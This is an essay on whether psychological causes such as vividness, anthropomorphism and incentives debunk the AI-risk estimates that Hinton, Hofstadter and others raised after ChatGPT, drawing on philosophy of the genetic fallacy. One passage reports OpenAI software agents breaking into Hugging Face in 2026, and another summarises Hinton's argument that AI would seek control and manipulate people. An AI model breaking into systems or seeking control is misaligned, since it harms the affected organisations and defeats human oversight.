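# Whether a psychological cause of belief change debunks AI risk estimates

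## The changed estimates and the psychological explanation of them

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language. Over the following months several well-known scientists announced that they now took the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) much more seriously, including the danger that it could cause human extinction. The scientists gave reasons for their change of view, but critics of such warnings have pointed to other causes, including the force of a striking conversation, the habit of seeing a mind behind fluent speech, and the rewards for sounding an alarm. Philosophers use the term "debunking argument" for the claim that a belief loses its support because of how it came about. Whether such an argument succeeds against estimates of AI risk depends partly on psychology and partly on what counts as evidence.

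### What a risk estimate is

Here, a risk estimate is a stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe by some date. For example, in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at better than 10%, a figure that a columnist repeated in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). When CBS News asked the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton in March 2023 about the chances of AI wiping out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. That answer has an event but no date or number, so nobody could tell from it alone whether he later became more worried or less.

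A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 to 100%. An update is a change of credence after new evidence or a new experience, whether the reasons for the change are good or bad.

The standard measure of how far a piece of evidence should move a credence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that someone starts with a credence of 5% in a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19. She then learns something three times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 19, or a credence of about 14%. If what she learned had been equally probable either way, the ratio would have been one and her credence should have stayed at 5%, however much the experience shook her.

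First-order evidence is evidence about the matter itself, which here means what AI systems can do, how fast they improve, and whether people can keep them under control. Hinton told the journalist Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months. That is evidence about Hinton, and further argument is needed to show that it also tells us something about AI.

### Two scientists who changed their view

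ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a network of simple computing units trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model. An open letter soon called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. More than 27,000 people had signed it by that May, when Brown reported on Hinton's warnings in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

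Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* won a Pulitzer Prize, had spent much of his life on the question of how a physical object can have a self. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim about the new AI systems, he described how his expectations had slowly collapsed. He had learned about computers around 1960, when the slightest typing error ruined a program, and he came to think of them as rigid. He believed that machines could in principle rival human intelligence but expected it to take hundreds of years. Then, perhaps twenty years before the interview, certain systems began to make him less sure. A computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Programs beat some of the best Go players, learned to translate, answered hard questions in plain language and wrote poetry. In his account, the chatbots came at the end of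 this series, and the acceleration caught him off guard.

Hofstadter also had a more theoretical reason. Loops, in which a system turns back on itself, are central to his account of the mind. Language models are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through the network in only one direction, and he told Kim that he would never have expected anything deep to come out of such a design. (This describes how a model produces a single word; the model then takes in that word as part of its input for the next.) He concluded that the human mind may be less mysterious than he had supposed. He was reporting that a theoretical expectation had failed, which is the sort of reason one hopes to find behind a large change in belief.

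Other passages in the same interview give a critic more support. Hofstadter holds that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world systematically and over a long time. He thought ChatGPT's words mostly do so, although he had also seen it "prove" that every number of the form 3n+1 is odd, which is false for n=1. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew where current systems were on it. But he also said it "feels like" there is something in the more advanced chatbots that merits the word "I". He was terrified and depressed, and thought about it practically every day. He gave no probability of extinction and said only that it was conceivable. Asked to imagine what "soon" meant for machines overtaking people, he said that part of him thought five years,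 part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

Hinton's case is better documented. He did much of the early work on neural networks, shared a Turing Award for it, and left Google in the spring of 2023, at 75, partly to retire and partly to speak freely about the danger of AI. Fortune (2023) quotes him telling MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI systems would become more intelligent than people, and how soon. *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, an online discussion of his interview with the New York Times, includes his older guess of 30 to 50 years or longer. A belief about timing is one premise of a risk estimate, and it can change a great deal while the other premises stay the same.

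Hinton changed his mind partly because of his experience using ChatGPT. Rothman (2023), in the New Yorker profile *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, reports that he grew more uneasy the more he used it. Hinton had replied to an interview request from Fox News with one line, "Fox News is an oxy moron", and he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It answered that the sentence implied that Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished. His reply to people who call such systems glorified autocomplete was that a program cannot become really good at predicting the next word without understanding the text.

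Another of Hinton's reasons was unrelated to conversation. By his own account, it came from trying to work out how a large language model might run on 30 watts instead of megawatts, using analog hardware, which computes with the physical quirks of a particular device as a brain does. This work led him to compare how digital networks and brains share what they learn. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Many digital computers can run exactly the same network. Each copy works out weight changes from different data, and the copies average those changes, so every copy gains what all of them learned. Brains cannot do this, because each person's connections work only in that person's head. A pupil learns from a teacher's sentences by slowly adjusting until he could have produced them himself, and whatever the teacher has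 not passed on in this way is lost when the teacher dies. Hinton had believed for fifty years that making computers more like brains would make them better. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he recalled deciding at the beginning of 2023 that the digital kind was simply the better form of intelligence.

People may tidy their recollections after a year, but a record from the time supports this one. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) reproduces the summary of a talk Hinton gave on May 25, 2023, within weeks of leaving Google. The summary contains nearly the whole comparison and concludes that digital systems "may soon be much more intelligent than us". It does not mention a chat, and someone who had never used ChatGPT could have followed the argument and judged it. That does not settle what changed Hinton's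 mind, and the argument is not wholly independent of what chatbots can do. When he gave the lecture again that autumn, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), he pointed to GPT-4 as a system that can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Brown also reports Hinton's argument for how greater intelligence could lead to catastrophe. Hinton said that sooner or later someone will give these systems the ability to set their own subgoals, and that gaining more control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. A system much smarter than people would also be good at manipulating them.

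Others described similar changes in themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined his own reaction to the new models, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote about his earlier resistance to worries about AI risk.

### What the critics say

A psychological explanation here means one that attributes a person's belief to a mental tendency instead of the person's reasons. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, offered several in October 2024 in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, The Batch. He wanted to explain why people who know the field well take positions on extinction that he thought were based more on science fiction than on science.

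Ng's answer is mostly about incentives. He said that companies training large models have pressed governments to burden their competitors with regulation, and that entrepreneurs can excite investors with the idea that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. He also argued that alarm easily draws attention and lets a company or legislator appear as a saviour, while new rules create customers for businesses that help others comply. Ng had also seen people begin with mild statements, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist. Then, he said, commitment and consistency bias sets in, and people feel bound by what they have said before.

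This does not fully explain why the estimates rose in 2023. Incentives explain what people say, but an entrepreneur can say that his product might end the world without believing it. Consistency bias explains why a person who has warned once keeps warning, but it would have made Hinton less likely to start warning in early 2023, since he had held the contrary opinion for half a century. Ng's letter does not discuss conversations with chatbots. He also wrote that the motives of any specific person are "hard to guess" and that substantive arguments carry the most weight. He had engaged with some of those arguments a year earlier, when he described in The Batch (2023) seeking out people who feared extinction to ask how they thought it could happen. They told him about engineered bioweapons and about AI driving humans extinct inadvertently.

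Anthropomorphism, which means ascribing human traits such as wants or feelings to something because it behaves like a human, more closely fits a sudden change after ChatGPT. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains in a passage reprinted in the Los Angeles Times column that AI has always been full of "often misleading anthropomorphic metaphors". Her examples are "thinking", "learning", "reasoning" and "understanding", all words that Hinton and Hofstadter use freely. She is criticising the whole field's vocabulary, not any one person's estimate. The columnist goes further and traces the current fear of extinction to episodes in which AI systems *seemed* to have developed minds of their own.

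The best-known of those episodes was the break-in by OpenAI's software agents at the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote an account of it in which the agents grew "giddy with excitement" and died trying. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whose reply Roberts quotes at length in *Why AI Isn’t Conscious*, called this "unwarranted anthropomorphism" and disputed it line by line, denying that the agents experience time, feel emotions or were ever alive. Roberts himself had come to believe that the agents were sentient just from reading Patel's essay, without any chat involved, and changed his mind after listening to Seth. Seth still thought the incident was serious and wanted AI companies to improve their containment.

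This charge is harder to make against Hinton than his talk of understanding suggests. He told Lazarus that it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't noticed because the aliens spoke very good English, a warning against being taken in by fluent speech. But he is not immune to it himself. Business Today's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says he trusts OpenAI’s GPT-4 chatbot* (2025) reports him saying that he tended to believe GPT-4 even though he should "probably be suspicious".

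Another explanation is vividness, which doesn't depend on attributing a human mind to the machine. Vividness is the concreteness, nearness and emotional force of an experience or a piece of information. Hinton knew in the abstract that language models were improving, but watching one explain a joke he had just made up was more vivid, and such an experience may change a person's beliefs more than the information in it warrants.

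By the autumn of 2026, versions of the charge were common in the press. That spring, the summary line of Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) had said that tales of AI with a will to survive "say more about us than they do about language models". Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) suggested that a person's position may depend on how deeply they had absorbed "The Terminator" or "The Matrix". Serazio (2026) restated the argument from incentives in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argued that the AI industry had "groomed" the public for years, building on a long history of stories about intelligent machines. Hinton had just told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and Ball held that the right reply to such claims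 was to address their framing, not the numbers.

The Los Angeles Times column also includes an objection that is not psychological. It quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on critical assumptions that nobody can test. This objection is about the case for the danger, so its strength does not depend on the emotions of people who believe in the danger. Philosophers have begun to examine objections of this kind. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs three that are common in the media. The three include the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but not the psychological charge.

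The first question about the psychological explanation is whether vividness or anthropomorphism did raise these people's estimates, or only sounds like something that would. If it did, a second question is whether this discredits the estimates, since a belief can have an embarrassing history and still be well supported. A third is whether the chats themselves provided evidence about the danger from AI. Hinton, for example, asked a machine to explain a joke he had just invented, and it did. Under the psychological explanation, this exchange counts only as a stimulus, but the machine's answer may also have been evidence.

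## When explaining a belief commits the genetic fallacy

Suppose the critics are right that conversations with ChatGPT alarmed people because they felt like conversations with a person. Anyone who concludes from this alone that AI is safe commits the genetic fallacy, which is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by its origin when the origin has no bearing on its truth. Sometimes the origin does have a bearing. If a man believes it is raining because he has just looked out of the window, the origin of his belief is an excellent reason to trust it.

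### The fallacy and its history

Arguments from origins are much older than the term "genetic fallacy". Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, quotes one against anthropomorphism from the early Greek philosopher Xenophanes. He observed that people give their gods human clothes, voices and bodies, and that horses that could draw would draw gods like horses. This is supposed to show that the Greeks were projecting. But Srinivasan points out that the gods might resemble humans all the same, so the Greeks could have been projecting and also been right. She grants that the story still feels as though it ought to count against Greek theology. The charge that people who fear AI have seen a human mind in a machine prompts much the same feeling.

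Srinivasan credits the term "genetic fallacy" to a 1934 book by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, while Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates it to the 1920s or 1930s. Cohen and Nagel meant two mistakes by it. The first is assuming that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time, as in stories about how "primitive" people founded government by a contract. The second is substituting the history of a science or an institution for an analysis of its logical structure.

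Four years later, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew the distinction that textbooks now associate with the fallacy. He separated the "context of discovery", or how someone came to an idea, from the "context of justification", or how well the facts support it. Reichenbach had lost his post in Berlin and fled to Istanbul in 1933, and Srinivasan suggests that he wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories for their "Jewish origin". In Hinton's case, the joke about Fox News would belong to discovery, and his lecture on how digital networks share what they learn would belong to justification.

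However, the two contexts can overlap. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, borrows an example from Larry Wright about a driver who hears a clunking noise and comes to believe that her car needs servicing. The noise is both the cause of her belief and her reason for it. A conversation with a chatbot could in principle also be both the cause of a belief about AI risk and a reason for it.

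Klement found that some textbooks apply the term "genetic fallacy" only to rejecting a belief because of its origin, while others also include accepting one. He prefers to treat the two alike, and gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study showed that voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive does not make the position wrong, just as her courage would not make it right if she had lost campaign money by taking it. Likewise, Ng's point that alarm about AI can attract investors does not show that the alarm is mistaken, and Hinton's decision to leave Google, partly so that he could speak freely, does not show that he is correct.

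### Bulverism

In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis described the related habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining the error. He named it after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and hears his mother reply that his father says so only because he is a man. Bulver realises that he never needs to refute anyone. According to the Foundation for Economic Education, Lewis's two real examples were the Freudians, who explained beliefs by psychological complexes, and the Marxists, who explained them by economic class.

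Lewis accepted psychological explanations of a belief once it had been shown to be wrong. Suppose a man works out that he has a large bank balance, and someone suspects wishful thinking. The only way to find out whether he is right is to check the figures. His wishes are irrelevant if the arithmetic is right, though they may help explain the mistake if it is wrong. Lewis also noticed that anyone can use Bulver's method. An unbeliever can say that Christians want comfort, and a Christian can say that unbelievers want to escape judgement. Similarly, a person whose fear of AI is explained psychologically can reply that sceptics can't bear to think about the danger, but neither explanation addresses whether AI is dangerous.

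The bank balance is a convenient example for Lewis because anyone can check a sum. Nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction that way, so people have to rely partly on the estimator's judgement. Lewis also thought that a belief's origins sometimes matter. Later in the same essay he wrote that a belief "which can be accounted for entirely in terms of causes is worthless". By "causes" he meant mindless events as opposed to reasons. A critic of AI alarm could use this principle, but she would have to show that causes account for the *whole* of the belief.

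### An example from the AI debate

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, comes very close to Bulver's method. Discussing people who warn that AI threatens humanity, it says the question "is not whether they are right, since they are not", but why they make such charges at all. This would be unobjectionable if the commentary had shown elsewhere that they were wrong.

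He does offer some evidence, a list of failed predictions of disaster that includes a 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine and an early-1970s claim that the planet could not sustain four billion people. A long record of false alarms is a reason to be suspicious of a new one, but it is weak evidence about extinction. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to list it, so any list of past extinction warnings will contain only failures, however dangerous the world has been. One of his examples also weakens his case. He cites a pundit who predicted in 2019 that a coming pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths, and replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. The pundit was right that a pandemic was coming, though the predicted death toll was too high by that count.

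The author also argues that nuclear weapons are the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. He supports the claim about nuclear weapons by describing missiles that could reach their targets in under 40 minutes, but he does not defend the word "only", which is the part that matters for AI. And if one technology has already put whole societies at risk, then past fears about technology were not all panics.

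Most of the rest of the commentary traces the alarm to its causes, which the author says are films made under the threat of nuclear war, a loss of faith in democratic government after failures such as the 2008 financial crisis, and competition for attention on the internet. He argues directly against the fear that automation will destroy jobs, because it has always created more of them, but that is a separate question. He never addresses an argument for the danger, such as Hinton's claim that gaining control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. The commentary therefore gives some reason to start out sceptical of the warnings, but nothing close to a reason to conclude that "they are not".

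### When a cause does bear on the truth

Klement set out several forms of argument from origins that are not fallacious, and an example makes their differences easier to see. Suppose a woman comes to believe, after an evening talking to a chatbot, that AI will cause a catastrophe. A critic says she is alarmed because the chat felt human.

In the simplest of Klement's forms, the fact that makes a belief true also helps to cause it. For example, someone believes the cat is on the mat because she sees it there. Beliefs about the future cannot have this sort of origin, because a catastrophe in 2035 cannot cause anyone's alarm today. Another of Klement's forms suits forecasts better. In this form, a present fact causes the belief and also makes it likely to be true. An astronomer's belief in next year's eclipse, for instance, comes from the present positions of the sun and moon. For the woman,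 the present fact would be something about the chatbot, perhaps that it can follow a line of thought it has never met before. People disagree about whether that fact makes a catastrophe likely, and the critic's remark doesn't address that question.

Klement also considers whether a belief came from a reliable process, meaning one that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. A belief from such a process is probably true. His standard example is good eyesight in daylight. Nobody can claim that feeling that a chat is human reliably indicates a coming catastrophe, because there is no record of whether catastrophe followed when people had that feeling.

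The critic will say that the process is unreliable. Klement compares unreliable processes to wishful thinking and to the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. He points out that even the eight-ball is right half the time. A belief based only on the toy's answer has no support, but that answer isn't a reason to believe the opposite either. If the woman's alarm came from a process like this, the probability of a catastrophe is the same as it was before her chat.

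To show that she is probably wrong, the critic must show that her belief came from an "anti-reliable" process, one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement thinks such processes are rare. His examples are teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and an arrangement of mirrors that makes a cat under the mat appear to be on top of it. In the chatbot case, the critic would have to argue that conversations feel more human when AI is *less* dangerous. One could invent a reason for this, but neither Ng's letter nor Mitchell's complaint about metaphors contains one.

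A way of forming beliefs about rare events can be anti-reliable by Klement's definition even though it gives no evidence against those beliefs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 new technologies will cause a catastrophe, and a nervous man fears one in ten of the technologies at random. He will fear about 100 of them, and only about one of those will be dangerous. About 99 of his 100 fears are false, which makes his fear anti-reliable by Klement's definition. Yet learning that he fears a particular technology gives us no reason to think it safer, since the chance that it is dangerous is still 1%. Klement's own example of trusting an astrologer's very detailed predictions seems to be of this type. Such predictions are nearly always false because detailed claims about the future nearly always are, not because astrology is worse than guessing.

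The CSIS commentary looks strongest when read as arguing that people are drawn to stories of apocalypse, that such stories are almost always false, and that the one about AI is therefore probably false too. But the support for this conclusion comes from the rarity of catastrophes, so someone who knew nothing about the psychology of apocalyptic stories could reach it just as well.

### Alarm as evidence

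The critic's opponent often treats the fact that people hold a belief as evidence for it, as in "experts who used GPT-4 became alarmed, so there is something to fear". Klement calls this "self-referential abduction". Abduction is inference to the best explanation, and here it concludes that a belief is true because its truth would best explain why people hold it.

His everyday example is a man who feels sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens but can't remember how he knows. The man knows he rarely picks up such beliefs at random. The best explanation of his confidence is that he read the news somewhere reliable, so he concludes that the belief is true. The argument about GPT-4 works the same way. Experts became alarmed, and the best explanation is that they recognised something dangerous, so something dangerous is there. This is a respectable argument, and people use similar ones whenever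 they trust a doctor's worried expression.

A psychological explanation can properly answer the argument that experts' alarm is evidence of danger. If the experts would have become alarmed even without a real danger, because the conversations were vivid or the machine seemed like a person, then the best explanation of their alarm may no longer be that they recognised one. Klement stresses that such a reply can look just like the genetic fallacy without committing it. The critic has shown only that one argument for the danger fails, not that AI is safe, and she was entitled to bring up causes because the argument was already about them.

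She does have to show that her explanation is better, not just possible. In Hinton's case, the feel of the chats would help explain why he changed his mind so soon after ChatGPT appeared, but it explains less well why his lecture that May was about copies of a network averaging their weights. The person making the argument also has to explain all of the data, including experts such as Ng who know the field well and did not become alarmed. Even a successful inference would show only that there is "something to fear", and would not give a probability.

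Another of Klement's examples helps to separate an expert's alarm from the expert's reasons. A mathematician finishes a long, surprising proof, doubts it, and reassures herself that she is good at this and usually right. If a colleague then points out that she was exhausted or under pressure to publish, the reassurance loses much of its force. But the proof is as good or as bad as before, and anyone able to follow it can check it. Hinton's reputation is like the reassurance, and a story that vivid chats changed his mind can weaken it. His comparison of digital networks with brains is more like the proof, though much less conclusive.

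### The argument that there is no such fallacy

Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science at Ghent University, thinks the genetic fallacy is a mistaken category. He argues in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that there is no principled line between the reasons for a belief and a causal explanation of it. He accepts that some arguments from origins are bad. For example, the tobacco industry argued against smoking bans by pointing out that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, but we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. Many beliefs lack such evidence, and Boudry thinks their origins are very informative.

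Boudry gives the example of a Ouija board, where people rest their hands on a glass that spells out messages, and everyone sincerely denies pushing it. Scientists explain this by tiny muscle movements that people make without noticing. Boudry says it would be absurd to insist that this explanation makes the belief in ghosts no less likely to be true. Similarly, if a friend claims that the CIA is tapping his phone and you then learn that he suffers from delusions of persecution, you will stop taking the claim seriously, even though it could still be true.

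Boudry is right about how people should respond in both cases, but neither requires giving up the idea of the fallacy. Once we know that muscle movements produce the messages, the messages are no longer evidence for ghosts. We then disbelieve in ghosts because of everything else we know about the world, and a person without that knowledge would be left with no opinion. Similarly, suppose the deluded friend tells you that his neighbour is away for the weekend, and you decide that you can't rely on him. You would return to your earlier estimate rather than conclude that the neighbour is at home. That estimate might be one in four for the neighbour being away, but it is close to zero for a CIA wiretap.

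A reader's comment under the post makes a related objection, that Boudry conflates whether a belief is true with whether a person is rational to hold it. Boudry seems to do this when he writes that cognitive science can explain why belief in God is so compelling "despite its falsity". The science he describes explains why people believe in God but can't show that the belief is false. Lewis criticised this move of assuming a belief is false and then explaining why people hold it.

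Boudry's argument is still partly right, because a belief's origin matters more when there is less independent evidence for it, and risk estimates have much less evidence behind them than the claim that smoking is harmful. But he sets the standard too high when he asks for "rock-solid" justification before the origin stops mattering, since evidence comes in degrees. Anyone can examine Hinton's reasons for expecting digital systems to overtake people, whatever first made him think of them. Getting from those reasons to a figure such as 10% takes a good deal of judgement that nobody else can inspect, so a psychological explanation is more relevant to the figure than to the reasons.

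### Four conclusions a critic might draw

A critic who has found a psychological cause for someone's alarm about AI might conclude that the person's risk estimate is false, that it is too high, that the alarm gives other people no evidence of risk, or that the person is unjustified in holding the estimate. Critics seldom say which they mean, and the four conclusions need quite different support.

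A 10% risk estimate is compatible with a decade without a catastrophe, so it is not obvious what it would mean for the estimate to be false. Presumably the critic means that the catastrophe will not happen. The cause of someone's alarm can support that conclusion only if it tends to produce alarm more often where there is no danger than where there is, and the critics have not claimed this about vivid or human-like chats.

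Calling an estimate "too high" is a more modest charge, but it requires something to compare the estimate with. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the evidence supports 15%, and that a vivid conversation pushed a woman from 1% to 10%. Her estimate is still too low, even though the push had nothing to do with the evidence. A critic could infer the direction of the push from a known tendency to exaggerate, but to say that her estimate ended up too high, he also needs a view, based on evidence about AI, of what it should have been.

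The claim about onlookers is the only one of the four conclusions that a cause of the kind the critics describe can establish by itself. Suppose such a cause explains all of the woman's alarm, and she would have become just as alarmed whether or not AI was dangerous. Then the likelihood ratio of her alarm is one, and other people should not change their credence when they hear about it. But this gives them no reason to feel safer, and it doesn't apply to any arguments she offers along with her alarm. If the cause explains only part of the alarm, the alarm may still be evidence, though weaker.

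The remaining charge is that she is unjustified. Klement allows that a haphazard origin may show this on some theories of justification. But reasons can later support a belief that began in some other way. If the woman goes home, reads the arguments on both sides and finds that the case for the danger holds up, her belief no longer rests on the chat. The critic might answer that the chat biased her reading, but he would have to support that further claim.

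The woman's method is also hard to identify. Srinivasan imagines a critic who tells her that her feminism is only the product of a left-wing education. She would reply that it comes from reflecting on the experiences of women, and she sees no neutral way to decide which description of the method is correct. The critic of AI alarm faces the same problem, since he may say that the woman let a fluent machine charm her on the same evening that she says she was finding out what it could do. To show that the cause of her belief leaves it unjustified, he needs a principle for deciding which origins remove justification. Katia Vavova is among the philosophers who have tried to supply one, while Srinivasan counts herself and Roger White among those who doubt that any will work.

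## The debunking argument, premise by premise

Suppose the woman who spent an evening with a chatbot came away with a risk estimate of 15%, up from 5% the day before (the numbers are invented). A critic who wants to show that the rise is unjustified, and not just to describe where it came from, needs an argument along these lines:

1. Her estimate rose because of X, where X is something like the vividness of the chat or its human feel.
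2. X does not track the truth about AI risk.
3. She has no adequate support for the higher figure that is independent of X.
4. So she should withdraw the rise.

The conclusion is only about the rise, so if the argument works, she should go back to 5% but no lower. Philosophers call this undercutting, which means removing the support for a belief without giving a reason to think it false. Srinivasan (2015) gives an example in *The Archimedean Urge*. Charlotte sees a book that looks red on a laboratory table, and then her chemistry teacher tells her that a red light is shining on it, which makes things of other colours look red. Charlotte should stop believing that the book is red, but she has learned nothing to suggest that it is blue.

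### What the premises have to mean

The word "because" in the first premise has to mean more than that the woman would have stayed at 5% without the chat. That would also be true if the chat had only made her curious, and she had then stayed up reading about how AI companies test their models. In *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, Korman and Locke (2021) distinguish the facts that a person treats as reasons from the facts that merely help her respond to those reasons. If you see a book in front of you, you believe it is there partly because the lights are on, but the lights are not your reason for believing it.

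Hinton's conversations with ChatGPT might have been like the lights. Perhaps they got him to take seriously a question he had thought was decades away, and his comparison of digital networks with brains then persuaded him. In that case, he would have changed his mind because of the chats, but the debunking argument would still fail at its first step, because the critic needs the higher estimate to rest on X. If X accounts for only part of the rise, the conclusion covers only that part.

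According to the second premise, X is an irrelevant influence, which *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines as a factor that has influenced someone's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The same factor can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. In Vavova's example, Elise's birthplace, San Francisco, may have shaped her views on gay rights without bearing on their truth, but it does bear on her belief about where she was born. Similarly, the human feel of a chatbot is good evidence that a machine can pass for a person, so it bears a little on Hinton's worry that AI systems will manipulate people. It is much less clear whether it has any bearing on the chance of extinction.

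It is also not obvious what it means to "track the truth" about a probability. A sensible test is whether X would have raised the woman's estimate just as much if the evidence of danger had been weaker. If a charming chatbot with no dangerous abilities would have alarmed her equally, then X does not track that evidence. It is less useful to ask whether she would still have reached 15% if no catastrophe were coming. She probably would have, but so would an excellent forecaster, since most events that a good forecaster rates at 15% never happen.

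Critics often leave out the third premise. They go straight from "you believe it because of X" and "X has nothing to do with the truth" to "so you should give it up". An example adapted from Srinivasan shows what is missing. You know that Mary tells the truth exactly half the time. She tells you that Liz is in Oxford, and you foolishly believe her. Then you see Liz in a library in Oxford. (In the original, Mary says that Liz is in Hawaii, and seeing Liz in Oxford shows that this is false.) You still came to believe that Liz is in Oxford because of Mary, and Mary's word is still worthless, but you would be silly to give the belief up. What you should believe depends on all your evidence, including evidence that a critic has not mentioned.

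The support also has to be independent of X, which can be hard to establish. Suppose the woman points to an article she read the morning after the chat and found persuasive. The article's argument doesn't depend on her chat, but her *finding it persuasive* might, if the chat changed how she weighs arguments about AI. She could check whether people who have never had such a chat find the article about as persuasive.

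### What learning about a cause can do

Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), distinguished two ways in which a belief's origin might leave it unjustified. The cause itself may prevent the belief from being justified from the start. If the woman raised her estimate only because the chatbot sounded human, the rise was unjustified whether or not anybody pointed this out. Or *learning* about the cause may undermine a justification she had. Suppose she weighed good evidence carefully, then read a convincing study which found that people in her position nearly always misjudge it. She was justified before she read the study, but perhaps she no longer is.

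A study like that is higher-order evidence, evidence about how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. It can matter even when it is misleading, whereas a cause that never operated can't block anything. Even if Charlotte's teacher is wrong about the red light, many philosophers would say Charlotte should give up her belief, because she has every reason to trust the teacher. Srinivasan notes that others think Charlotte may dismiss the testimony if it is in fact misleading.

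Learning what caused a belief does not always give you reason to doubt it. *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* opens with two cases where you seem to remember eating a durian, a tropical fruit, for breakfast. In the first, a friend says she watched you eat it. In the second, she says she watched you take a drug that reliably causes vivid false memories of eating unusual fruit. Both reports explain your memory, but only the second gives you a reason to stop trusting it. You can't tell from the memory itself, however vivid, which of the two happened. A critic of AI alarm has to show that the chat was more like taking the drug than like eating the durian.

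White also gave two warnings about arguments of this kind. One is that a causal story may only prompt a reassessment. If the woman is told that the chatbot charmed her, she might review her case for 15%, find it weak, and return to 5%. That would be sensible because her case is weak, so she should stay at 5% even if she later discovered that the chat had nothing to do with the rise.

His other warning is that the force of a causal story may really come from disagreement. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later realised that people of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments.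 Cohen found it disturbing that he apparently accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

White thinks what should disturb Cohen is that other intelligent people disagree with him. He considers a version of the story where Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that if it had any, they would reject the distinction. White grants that this would still undermine Cohen's belief. But the obvious explanation for why the students would reject it is that Harvard's professors are clever people who can make a strong case for their view, so the worry is still about disagreement.

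If White is right, critics of AI alarm may be wrong to rest their case on what caused Hinton's belief. Hinton and Ng know the same field and have come to very different conclusions. Their disagreement is a reason for Hinton to be less confident, whatever caused his belief, but it is also a reason for Ng to be less confident that the danger is small. A critic who wants only the alarmed people to become less confident needs some evidence that they are more likely to be mistaken.

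### Vavova's principle

Vavova replies that disagreement and irrelevant influence are two different sources of evidence that one has made an error. Merely possible disagreement can't be what worries us, because somebody could disagree with any belief, and we would have to worry about all of them. The worry can also remain when nobody disagrees. If you discovered that a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, including you, everyone's agreement would not reassure you. Similarly, if all users of ChatGPT overrated it by the same amount, they would agree with one another and all be wrong.

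Her main example is an imaginary experiment called "Primed". You watch a video and then read data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients, a subject you know nothing about. The data convince you that it does, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email you to say that, for half of the participants, they hid subliminal cues in the video that favoured a particular reading of the data. Everyone who saw the cues came to believe what the experimenters intended. They can't tell you which group you were in.

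You would be assuming exactly what is in doubt if you replied that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been lucky enough to miss the cues. Yet the experimenter can reasonably ignore the thought that somebody might have primed *her*. Vavova says this is because the experimenter faces only a possibility, as everyone always does, whereas you have evidence of a 50% chance that the cues distorted your reading.

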